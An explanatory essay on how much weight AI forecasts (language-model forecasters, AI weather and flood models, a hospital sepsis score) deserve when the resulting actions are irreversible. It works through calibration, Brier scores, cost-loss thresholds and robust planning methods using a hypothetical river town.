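# Deciding how much to trust AI forecasts when the resulting actions are irreversible

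## AI forecasts, irreversible actions and deep uncertainty

An AI forecast is a probability or a range that a machine-learning system produces for a future event. Such systems now forecast wars, floods, epidemics and the health of individual patients, cheaply enough that institutions can consult them routinely. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares the probabilities given by three AI systems with those given by human experts in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026).

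Most decisions that rest on a forecast can be corrected later, but a council that demolishes its town or a surgeon who removes an organ cannot undo the action if the forecast was misleading. How far to trust a forecast in such cases depends partly on values and partly on facts about how the forecasts are made and checked.

### Kinds of AI forecast

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude can forecast political and economic events if the question is precise enough to settle later. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives examples from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of these systems. One question was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between 2 June and 30 September 2025. Another was whether US health authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

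*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the investment firm Bridgewater's system produces a forecast. Several agents (copies of a language model that can use a search tool) work on the question separately. Each searches the news, searches again based on what it found, and then estimates a probability. Their answers can differ widely, because one agent misses a key article or uses the wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened before). A supervising agent then reads all the reasoning, identifies the disagreements and runs more searches to resolve them before it gives a combined probability. When a model combined the separate forecasts without searching further, it did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. Finally, the system applies a statistical correction.

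The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one such forecast. Asked whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, a system from the company FutureSearch gave a probability of 7%. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. It came with 212 sources and a list of reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that fifty years of vaccine work had failed. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, a person selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave 5 to 10%. The best AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but nobody can score the respiratory infection forecast until 2040.

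Weather models don't use news. Google DeepMind's FGN, presented in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), starts from two snapshots of the global atmosphere six hours apart and computes the next one. It then uses its own output to compute the one after that, and a 15-day forecast takes 60 of these steps. The model learns from past atmospheric states how one state tends to follow another. Random changes inside the network make each run slightly different, so a set of runs, called an ensemble, shows the range of weather that could follow.

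The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a system of the same type. The first version, which Lang and Magnusson describe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, was trained on 38 years of reconstructed past weather plus eight years of more recent data, and it produced 51 runs per forecast. ECMWF put a second version into service on 12 May 2026. The simplest way to get a probability from an ensemble is to count runs. If 15 of 51 show heavy rain in a valley, the chance is about 29%.

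Besides a weather model, a flood forecast needs a model that turns rain into river flow. ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026) describes one trained on 40 years of reconstructed weather and the flow records of more than 18,000 river basins. The developers then trained it further on real weather forecasts, because it would have to handle the errors in those forecasts when in use.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside hospitals' electronic records and estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every 15 minutes, the model combines 66 features of the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis. Each hospital system chooses the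 score that triggers an alert. With that threshold at 25, across almost 32,000 hospital stays around Boston, sepsis followed in 14.5% of the stays the model flagged, or about six false alerts for every true one. When each prediction was counted separately, as a clinician on the ward would see them, the figure fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

The river model errs in the other direction. In its tests, ECMWF found no false alarms for floods up to the size expected once in 50 years, but the model missed some real floods, especially the rarest. Changing a threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other, so the right setting depends on how much harm each error does.

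### Calibration and the Brier score

A system can rank cases well and still give them inaccurate probabilities. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review for clinicians, warns that a model may sort high-risk patients from low-risk ones but get the absolute risk wrong, and bedside decisions often depend on absolute risk. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system gives 100 events a 30% chance each and about 30 happen, it is well calibrated at that level; if 50 happen, its probabilities were too low.

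Developers can sometimes find the causes of miscalibration. Early AI weather models produced overly smooth weather, so their runs were too similar and, as Lang and Magnusson put it, "the forecasted probabilities do not match reality." Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, and may give 60% when 85% would be right. The usual remedy is to move the forecasts away from 50%, which can be done simply by multiplying the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, by a constant. With a constant of 2, a raw 60% becomes 69%, and a raw 30% becomes 16%. The forecast a decision-maker sees can therefore depend a good deal on a correction that someone fitted to earlier questions.

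Calibration is an incomplete measure of forecast quality because a forecaster can be well calibrated while telling people very little. Suppose ten towns face a possible flood and three of them flood. Forecaster A says 30% for every town. Forecaster B says 60% for five of the towns, including the three that flood, and 0% for the other five. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B is far more useful.

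The Brier score picks up the difference. It is the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over $N$ questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Forecaster A gets $(0.3-1)^2 = 0.49$ for each town that floods and $(0.3-0)^2 = 0.09$ for each that stays dry, which averages to 0.21. Forecaster B gets 0.16 three times, 0.36 twice and 0 five times, which averages to 0.12. Perfect foresight would score 0, and Bastani and colleagues note that always saying 50% scores 0.25.

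Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, class the Brier score among the "proper" scoring rules, those that discourage unjustified confidence. The algebra is short. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. For an event with a true chance of 30%, the honest report has an expected score of 0.21, while shading it to 10% or to 50% raises that to 0.25. The leftover term $p(1-p)$ also explains why raw scores on different sets of questions do not compare well. Near-certain events flatter everyone.

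### Irreversible actions

An irreversible action is one whose effects cannot be undone, or can be undone only at a cost far above that of having waited. The definition includes cost because, in the strict sense, every action is irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs one way, so even an afternoon of tennis uses up hours that nobody gets back. Sunstein suggests placing actions on a continuum according to what reversing them would cost. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, describes the degree of reversibility with three variables: how long the effects last, what revoking them costs, and how well a substitute could replace what was lost.

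On these measures a demolished town lies in the middle. Builders can replace the houses at great expense, but the neighbors will have scattered and the rebuilt church will be a copy. How much that matters depends on whether one cares about the town's function or its identity. A death lies at the far end because no sum could reverse it. So does the extinction of a species, for which Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) adds a second sense of "irreversible". People who object to losing a species mean that it was unique and that money is the wrong scale for its value, as well as that compensation would be expensive. The paper also considers both senses in medicine and public health.

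Releasing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, is a newer example of an irreversible action. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no one can roll back all the copies, and that the developer cannot make users adopt later fixes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise calls a downloaded model "impossible to retract". Whether the release does harm is a separate question, and permanence alone is no reason for special caution, as Sunstein illustrates with the loss of a wisdom tooth.

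Inaction can also be irreversible. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits for firmer evidence on climate change leaves later generations with whatever its country emits in the meantime. Cutting emissions also has permanent consequences, such as unrecoverable spending on new equipment and perhaps greater reliance on nuclear power, which has its own risks. Sunstein concludes that every option in a decision may carry irreversible losses. In a hospital, leaving a patient untreated can also cause permanent harm.

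### Deep uncertainty

An insurer of 100,000 houses does not know which of them will burn, but it has a good idea of how many. The economist Frank Knight called this kind of situation risk, and reserved "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities. Deep uncertainty is a wider notion than Knight's. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an account by the American research institute that did much to develop the idea, it exists when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

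1. the right model of how the main forces in a system relate to each other;
2. the probabilities of the key variables;
3. how to value the possible outcomes against one another.

*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, on water planning, gives a similar definition and adds disagreement over where the system's boundaries lie.

Flood risk on a river can easily meet all three conditions. Hydrologists may dispute whether drained farmland upstream or a warmer climate is driving the flood peaks. Two models that fit the past record equally well may give a 10% and a 50% chance of disaster. Residents who accept the same probability may still differ over what their homes are worth to them. An AI system asked for the chance of a disastrous flood will still return a single figure, such as 30%, which doesn't show whether it is based on a century of river gauge readings or a handful of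 news articles.

### A town on a river

Suppose an AI forecast gives a river town a 30% chance of a flood that would destroy it: 5% in the coming year and 25% later. Today's AI flood warnings don't extend nearly that far. Google's cover river floods up to seven days ahead and cyclones up to 15 (Matias and Brandt, *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, 2026), which is enough notice to evacuate people but not to move a town. A forecast for the coming years would have to come from another kind of system, perhaps a language model that reads river records and climate studies.

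The town has three options, with costs in millions of dollars or any other unit. Relocating now costs 100 whether or not the flood comes. Doing nothing costs 400 if the flood comes and 0 if it does not. The town can also wait a year and spend 10 gathering evidence. By the end of that year it will know whether a later flood is coming, and it can still move for 100.

| | Early flood (5%) | Late flood (25%) | No flood (70%) |
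|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Wait a year | 410 | 110 | 10 |

In the bottom row, the town spends 10 on evidence and waits a year. If the flood comes during that year, the town also loses 400. If the evidence shows that a flood is coming later, the town also pays 100 to move. If it shows that none is coming, the town stays where it is and has lost only the 10.

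The example simplifies the decision by assuming that a move begun now would be complete before an early flood could strike, that a year of study would remove all doubt, and that houses, lives and attachment to a place can be measured on one scale. It still shows why such choices are hard, because both moving and waiting can be irreversible mistakes. A town may give up its old streets for good and then see the river stay within its banks for a century, or it may wait and lose them to a flood within the year.

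The percentages appear only in the table's headings, and every cost would be the same whether the forecast was 3% or 60%, so the table doesn't show how much the forecast should count. One view is that the town should weight each cost by its forecast probability and choose the option with the lowest average cost. RAND and other advocates of robust planning would look for a plan that works tolerably well across many futures, whichever is most likely under the forecast. A line of economics that Sunstein traces to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher holds that it is worth paying something to keep an irreversible choice open while better information is on the way. Others would leave the decision to people and use the forecast only as advice. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends that clinicians use risk scores this way.

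## The case for acting on the stated probability

Choosing the option with the lowest probability-weighted loss works the same way for permanent actions as for temporary ones. Permanence makes some losses larger, and larger losses already count for more in the probability-weighted average.

### The action threshold

Suppose an action costs $C$ whatever happens, and would prevent a loss of $L$ if the event occurred. If the event has probability $p$, doing nothing costs $pL$ on average. Acting is cheaper when

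$$pL > C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

The ratio $C/L$ is the action threshold, where $L$ includes only the loss that acting would avoid. Meteorologists have used this "cost-loss" model since the 1960s, as Stephenson (2025) notes in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*.

Relocating the river town costs 100 and would avoid a loss of 400, so the threshold is 25%, leaving aside the option of waiting. A forecast of 30% is above the threshold, since doing nothing would cost $0.3 \times 400 = 120$ on average, compared with 100 for moving. If the move left farmland worth 50 in the flood's path, the avoidable loss would fall to 350 and the threshold would rise to about 29%.

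Irreversibility affects the decision through the values of $C$ and $L$. Suppose the residents value their old streets and church at 30 beyond the cost of new buildings. Moving then costs 130, the threshold rises to 32.5%, and the same forecast now favors staying. But if the flood would also kill people, which the town counts as a further loss of 200, the threshold drops to about 22% and moving is better again. Both moving and staying can cause permanent losses, so a blanket rule against irreversible action can lead to a larger average loss. A council that refused to demolish anything on a probability below 50% would, at 45%, accept an average loss of 180 to avoid paying 100.

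If the council ignores the forecast and stays put, it is still acting as though the chance of a flood were below 25%, and it needs some reason to believe that. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht makes a similar point about parole, hiring and intensive-care beds in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*. He is replying to *AI Snake Oil*, a book that proposes replacing some predictions with partial lotteries. He argues that a predictive system should be compared with the human procedure it would replace, and that refusing to predict only makes decisions arbitrary. His argument assumes that someone has tested the system and found it better than current practice, which he agrees is necessary.

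### How wrong the forecast would have to be

The town's forecast is only 5 percentage points above the threshold. Suppose that events the forecaster gave a 30% chance have happened 22% of the time. At 22%, doing nothing costs $0.22 \times 400 = 88$ on average, which is less than 100, so the town should stay.

This suggests testing any such decision by working out the probability at which the choice would reverse, then comparing the forecast's distance from that threshold with the forecaster's known error. A forecast of 60% would be 35 points above the town's threshold, so the decision would hold even if the forecast were considerably biased. At 30%, a routine correction could reverse the decision. Doubling the log-odds, for example, would lower the forecast to 16%.

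A margin of 5 points is also hard to check against a short record. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 100 forecasts of 30%, the share that come true will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/100}$, or 4.6 points. A forecaster whose 30% forecasts come true only 25% of the time in the long run could therefore look well calibrated. It would take about 340 forecasts to bring two standard deviations down to 5 points, and those forecasts would have to be for events similar to the town's flood. The cost estimates also need checking, because if the relocation ran 20% over budget, the threshold would rise to 30% and moving would have no advantage.

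On the other hand, a wrong decision costs little on average when the true probability is close to the threshold, and much more when it is far from it. If the true chance is 22% and the town moves, it pays 12 more on average than if it had stayed. If the true chance is 5%, it pays 80 more.

Under the same test, a poor forecast can justify a minor action. Counted individually, the Boston sepsis alerts were right only 4% of the time. Few people would accept surgery on that evidence, but a quick check of the patient is still worthwhile if its burden, including the attention that false alerts use up, is less than one twenty-fifth of the harm it would prevent after a true alert.

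### Statistical and expert judgment

If the council sets the AI forecast aside, it will probably turn to experts. Psychologists compared expert judgment with statistical formulas long before language models existed. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies on a wide range of subjects. The studies compared a "clinical" method, in which a person weighs the evidence informally, sometimes with colleagues, with a "mechanical" method, in which a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the evidence into a prediction. The mechanical method was almost always as good or better. People are generally good at collecting relevant information but seem to lose accuracy when they combine it.

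Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock gathered testable predictions from political experts over many years and found that these were barely more accurate than those of "dart-throwing chimps". Superforecasters do much better, and the best AI systems now roughly match them.

The medical evidence is less one-sided. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between doctors and formal rules mainly to different thresholds for calling a case positive. A doctor who orders tests at the slightest suspicion will miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms than a rule with a high cutoff, without necessarily knowing more than the rule's designers did. Which approach is better depends on the harm done by each kind of error, so some apparent disputes about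 trusting a machine may actually be about $C$ and $L$.

### Algorithm aversion

People often prefer a human forecaster even when an algorithm is generally more accurate. Sunstein and Gaffe (2025), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, expect this preference to cause public resistance when government agencies adopt algorithms. In the best-known experiments, by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, participants watched an algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their own pay. Those who had watched the algorithm were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it beat the person. According to their abstract, quoted in Agile Brand Guide's *Algorithmic aversion*, people "more quickly lose confidence in algorithmic than human forecasters" after the same mistake.

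People penalize an algorithm more heavily than a human forecaster for the same error, though some loss of trust after an error is reasonable. They may also see an error where there was none. If the town relocates because of a 30% flood forecast, there is a 70% chance that the river never floods the old site. If no flood comes, many residents would conclude that the forecast was wrong, although a single dry outcome is weak evidence against 30%.

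More recent work suggests that the aversion depends on circumstances. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, examines errors so obvious that people with little expertise confidently recognize them. As the title indicates, such errors also put people off human advisers. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes an analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues that combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, by about half a standard deviation on average. A family deciding whether to leave its home might well want its own circumstances considered.

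Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on reducing people's aversion to algorithms and found a small average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people interact with the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55.

Even people who are enthusiastic about AI forecasting can resist a forecast they dislike. Astral Codex Ten describes asking two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. The author's own movement was putting money and energy into this cause. The systems put the probability at 1% and 2.2%. The author decided that the question was probably outside the range in which such systems are good, and admitted that this was "a bad look". That judgment may have been right, since the systems have had far less testing on unusual long-term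 questions. A better response would be to write down the probability below which the campaign is no longer worth funding, and then ask whether the systems' errors on such questions are large enough to change the decision.

### Aid released by a forecast

Humanitarian agencies already use forecasts to release money before a disaster, a practice they call anticipatory action. Many of the forecasts come from conventional weather and river models, but the same decision rule could use an AI forecast. The largest funder is the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). CERF (2025) describes country plans that fix the forecast trigger, the activities and the money in advance, for shocks of a severity expected about once in three to five years. When Hurricane Melissa approached Cuba in October 2025, the country's plan took effect within four minutes of the forecast reaching its trigger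 and released $4 million, five days before the storm made landfall.

Choosing a trigger means giving up some confidence to gain time. For *Managing basis risks effectively*, Thompson and Gibbins (2026) surveyed 28 practitioners and interviewed six about how they handle this trade-off. A cyclone often leaves only two or three days to act, so an agency that waits for near-certainty may have no time left. Agencies can speed up their operations, improve the forecast or accept a lower trigger. One interviewee did not trust the model's estimates of how rare each event was, and adjusted the thresholds until the scheme paid out about as often as intended.

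False alarms are a normal result of this design. If the forecast is reliable and the trigger is 75%, about a quarter of activations will be in vain. The real rate could be higher or lower if the forecast is miscalibrated. Thompson and Gibbins found that agencies do not routinely evaluate forecasts on the quantity that matters for the decision, and often choose forecasts by availability and reputation. An agency that skips this evaluation can calculate its action threshold but doesn't know the forecast error to compare it with.

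A 75% trigger looks surprisingly high for cheap aid. Stephenson takes one tenth as a typical ratio of cost to loss for users of weather warnings, which implies a threshold of 10%. But money spent in vain may be missing when a real disaster comes, and repeated false alarms make people less willing to trust the scheme. Including these effects in $C$ raises the threshold. Thompson and Gibbins suggest graded triggers, with a different threshold for each action. An agency might check which staff are available at low confidence, and set up shelters or evacuate an area at high confidence. In *Forecast-based financing*, Coughlan de Perez et al. (2015) had earlier proposed a method for matching actions to warnings that accounts for the risk of acting in vain.

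The best evidence that early aid helps comes from a randomized trial of World Food Programme payments in 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) compared households that received cash within days of a flood's peak with others that received the same amount a month or more later. The payments were about $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. Before the second group was paid, the early group scored 2.4% higher on a measure of food consumption and 0.18 standard deviations higher on life satisfaction. Once both groups had received the cash, their results were similar. *The importance of being early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) found that households in Bangladesh given cash ahead of a forecast flood lost fewer assets and were still better off three months later.

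The floods in the Christian trial did arrive, and the organizers had chosen the recipients beforehand, so the trial measured the benefit of acting early on a correct forecast but not the losses from acting on a wrong one. According to Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action*, other evaluations have put the return on anticipatory aid at 1.5 to 2 times that of aid after a disaster, but they calculate returns so differently that they are hard to compare. One of the two reviews that document summarizes found no study that followed households for more than six months.

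Most of the actions tied to these triggers are cheap. Agencies activated plans 146 times in 2025 and released almost $120 million for 9.6 million people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). That is about $12.50 per person. The most common actions were cash and vouchers, early warnings and health work. An agency can't easily recover cash after a false alarm, but its loss is limited and the family can still use the money. CERF's 2025 activations also paid for tents, water treatment and, in Haiti, support for evacuation. None of those activations involved demolishing homes or permanently moving a town. These schemes therefore support the threshold rule mainly where $C$ is small and the forecast can be badly wrong without making the action a mistake, and they are a weak precedent for relocating a town with a margin of 5 points.

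### Decisions made only once

The main objection to the rule is that averages mean little to someone who faces a decision only once. If the town stays, it will lose either 400 or nothing, never the 120 in the calculation. There is also a 70% chance that it will have spent 100 for no benefit if it relocates.

A national government responsible for 100 such towns on unrelated rivers, by contrast, would face a cost of 10,000 for relocating them all and an average cost of 12,000 for leaving them. Leaving them would be cheaper only if fewer than 25 flooded, which has a probability of about 11%. Thompson and Gibbins draw the same distinction between an insurer, which can spread chance losses over many events, and a community, which lives through one event at a time and can't offset its dead against lives saved elsewhere. Even the insurer is at risk if a single faulty model produced all the forecasts,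 because an error shared by every forecast doesn't average out.

Defenders of the rule reply that it doesn't depend on repetition. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions will make even a single choice as if maximizing expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value each outcome. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, called independence, is that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, if the other 70% is the same in both gambles.

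Utility need not be proportional to money. If losing the whole town is six times as bad as paying for relocation, rather than four times, the threshold falls from 25% to about 17%. Fear of an unrecoverable loss is then a reason to act at a lower probability. Stephenson found a similar effect in a simulated month of daily warnings about a rare hazard. The setting that minimized the average total loss gave false alarms on 8% of the safe days, while the setting that best limited unusually large total losses gave them on 23%. By Stephenson's formula, switching from the first setting to the second raises the share of hazardous days with a warning from about 47% to 75%.

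Some philosophers and economists reject the independence condition, and many people violate it in experiments. The reply also leaves open where the probability should come from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the argument to choices where no probabilities are given, and showed that a consistent chooser acts as if they had assigned their own. A council could satisfy all of Savage's conditions while believing the chance of a flood is 10%, so consistency alone gives it no reason to adopt the AI's 30%.

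## The case for choosing plans that work across many futures

A council may put the chance of a flood at 10% and distrust an AI forecast of 30%. If it can find a plan that works tolerably well at either probability, it doesn't have to decide which is right. Researchers in decision making under deep uncertainty look for such plans. The field developed largely around Robert Lempert and Steven Popper at RAND, and Marjolijn Haasnoot and Jan Kwakkel in the Netherlands. Researchers in the field use forecasts, often a great many, but think it's a mistake to base a decision on just one.

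*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls the usual procedure "predict-then-act". Experts combine the evidence into a best estimate of the future, then recommend the best action given that estimate. This works well when the predictions are accurate and nobody disputes them. Otherwise, it can lead to gridlock, with people arguing over the projection instead of the solutions, or to overconfidence, with people choosing a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) says that for problems such as climate change, seeking predictions can be "counterproductive and sometimes dangerous".

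The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's main dams, has funded research into better flow predictions since 2004 but has seen only limited improvement. According to the agency's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), earlier probabilistic projections "did not convey the actual risks facing the system" and contributed to too little protection against the drought that began in 2000. A defender of the threshold rule could answer that the agency needed better probabilities, and there is no way to test whether they would have led to better protection.

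Lempert and his colleagues want plans that rarely fail. They also want planners to know beforehand which conditions would make a plan fail, so that the planners can watch for those conditions and have an alternative ready.

### Robust Decision Making

RAND's main method for finding such plans is Robust Decision Making. It reverses the usual analysis by starting with a plan and searching for the futures in which that plan would fail. One of its early users was the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in a part of Southern California that was turning from farmland into suburbs. The agency's 2005 plan would have raised groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, but it did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan.

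Analysts and decision-makers first list the uncertainties they can't control, the options they can choose, the relationships that link the two to results, and the measures they will use to judge those results. Here the uncertainties included the future climate, the cost of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology and whether the agency would meet its own recycling and groundwater targets. A computer model of the region's water system supplied the relationships. The measure was the plan's cost up to 2030, including the cost of any shortages, and the agency defined failure as a total at least 20% above the best estimate.

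Next, the analysts run the plan through many simulated futures. RAND used 200, each with its own combination of assumptions. The model calculates what would happen under each combination, regardless of how likely it is. The 2005 plan failed in about 120 of them.

A list of 120 failures is not much use to a manager, so the analysts then searched the results for the simplest conditions that separated failure from success. Three of the six uncertain quantities mattered, and only in combination: rainfall at least 10% lower, a drop of 3% or more in the share of rain that seeps into the region's aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency had expected. The plan would become very expensive if all three happened, but otherwise it should do reasonably well. The managers could now discuss one specific kind of future instead of the climate in general.

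The last steps are to revise the plan and compare the trade-offs. RAND tested six alternatives. Some were fixed 25-year schedules, like the original. In others, the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if it passed a preset limit. Adding only these checks to the 2005 plan cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. Adopting every proposed improvement would have removed nearly all of them, but was the hardest to carry out. The agency chose the plan with regular checks, plus some early spending on recycling and on storing surplus water for dry years, which failed in 25 cases. Lempert and colleagues report that it won support even among ratepayers who doubted climate change.

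These failures occurred in a model that RAND built, and 25 failures in 200 cases does not mean a 12.5% chance of failure, because nobody assigned the cases probabilities. The comparison between plans is still informative, because nearly all of the improvement came from agreeing to review the plan every five years and very little came from the extra construction.

### Regret in the river town

To compare plans across futures without averaging over them, planners can set a standard and count the futures in which each plan meets it, as RAND did for the Inland Empire. They can also use regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. A common rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret across the futures is smallest.

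Suppose the river town considers only two possibilities, a late flood and no flood. The best plan is to relocate now if the flood is coming, at a cost of 100, and to do nothing if it isn't, at a cost of 0. Waiting a year costs 110 with the flood and 10 without it, so its regret is 10 either way. That is by far the lowest maximum regret of the three plans, since relocating now has a regret of 100 if no flood comes and doing nothing has a regret of 300 if one does.

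Adding a flood within the year to the possible futures makes waiting the worst of the three plans and relocating the best. In that future, waiting would cost 410 and relocating 100, so waiting has a regret of 310.

| Regret | Early flood | Late flood | No flood | Largest, early flood left out | Largest, all three futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate now | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
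| Wait a year | 310 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 310 |
| Wait behind a barrier | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The plan in the bottom row comes from stress-testing the plan to wait, which means checking how it fares under severe or unexpected conditions, regardless of their probability. Waiting does well unless the flood arrives within the year. The new plan is therefore to wait behind a temporary barrier that holds for the year. The barrier and the study together cost 20, compared with 10 for the study alone. If a flood comes early or the study shows that one will come later, the town moves for another 100. The plan costs 120 in those two futures and 20 in the third, so its regret is 20 in all three.

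The barrier plan is never the best choice in hindsight, but it always comes close. It wasn't on the council's original list. Lempert and colleagues regard finding new plans like this as one of the main benefits of the method, since a clear description of how one plan fails shows people what problems the next one needs to solve.

### Adaptive pathways and signposts

Waiting behind a barrier means making another decision later. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and others developed a method, usually called adaptive pathways, for planning sequences of such decisions. In *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2026), Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, including Kwakkel, describe such a strategy as a set of first actions, long-term options and signals for when to adapt. For each action, planners work out the conditions under which it will stop meeting its goal and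 which other actions would still be possible at that point. They try to avoid early steps that rule out too many later ones.

Planners agree in advance on signposts, which are observations that trigger a change of plan when they reach a set level. A useful signpost has to appear well before the current plan stops working, because the next action takes time to prepare.

London's defenses against tidal flooding are the best-known application. They include 330 km of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates, the largest being the Thames Barrier. The plan for their future, first published in 2012, benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The plan is based on an estimate that the sea will rise 90 cm by 2100, but planners can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 m, according to the agency's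 *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). The agency monitors ten indicators of change to decide whether to act earlier or later than scheduled. It reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten.

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes how the current flood defences will become inadequate. Operators close the barrier when a forecast tide would overtop the walls upstream. As the sea rises, they will have to close it more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes the barrier less reliable. Raising the upstream walls would let higher tides pass safely, so the barrier would close less often. However, the agency expects that by about 2070 the barrier will no longer give the required protection against storm tides. Design and construction take many years, so the agency has to choose a replacement or an upgrade by 2040.

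The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* summarizes the agency's first full review, in which it moved the deadline for raising the upstream defenses from 2065 to 2050 and the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040. The sea was rising faster than before. The costs and benefits of the options for a successor had moved closer together, so the agency kept all of them open. Until it chooses one, it will need rights to the land for each, in an estuary where land is in great demand.

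A wrong projection does less harm in this plan than in most. The agency has already worked out how high the walls must be in each phase, and if the sea rises faster than expected, only the dates change. But those dates come from climate projections, and the plan could fail if the sea rose so quickly that 30 years was no longer enough time to choose and build a new barrier. One option, storing flood water in four marshes, would need more reliable flood forecasts than the agency has now.

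The river town has a harder problem because a disastrous flood may come after years of ordinary readings, so the first clear signal is the flood itself. Sea level rises gradually, and a tide gauge shows the rise decades before a barrier becomes inadequate. The method therefore suits gradual change much better than sudden events, unless a plan such as the temporary barrier protects people while they look for the signal.

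### What an AI forecast is for

On this view, a council should not let the AI forecast choose the plan, but it can still use the forecast. The simplest way is to treat the probabilities as one set of weights among several. Suppose that one river model puts the chance of a flood at 10% (1% early and 9% late) and another, equally credible, puts it at 50% (15% early and 35% late). The AI forecast lies between them. The average cost of each plan is then:

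| Average cost | Lower river model (10%) | AI forecast (30%) | Higher river model (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 40 | 120 | 200 |
| Wait a year | 23 | 55 | 105 |
| Wait behind a barrier | 30 | 50 | 70 |

The barrier plan is cheapest under two of the three sets of weights and costs only 7 more than the cheapest plan under the third. The council can choose it without deciding which source to believe, and someone who trusted the AI forecast completely would choose it too. Choosing a plan that works across many futures and trusting the forecast lead to different choices only when the plan that looks best under the stated probability does badly under other credible ones. Waiting comes close to being such a plan if the barrier is unavailable. It would cost just over half as much as relocating on the AI's figures, but slightly more than relocating on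 those of the higher river model.

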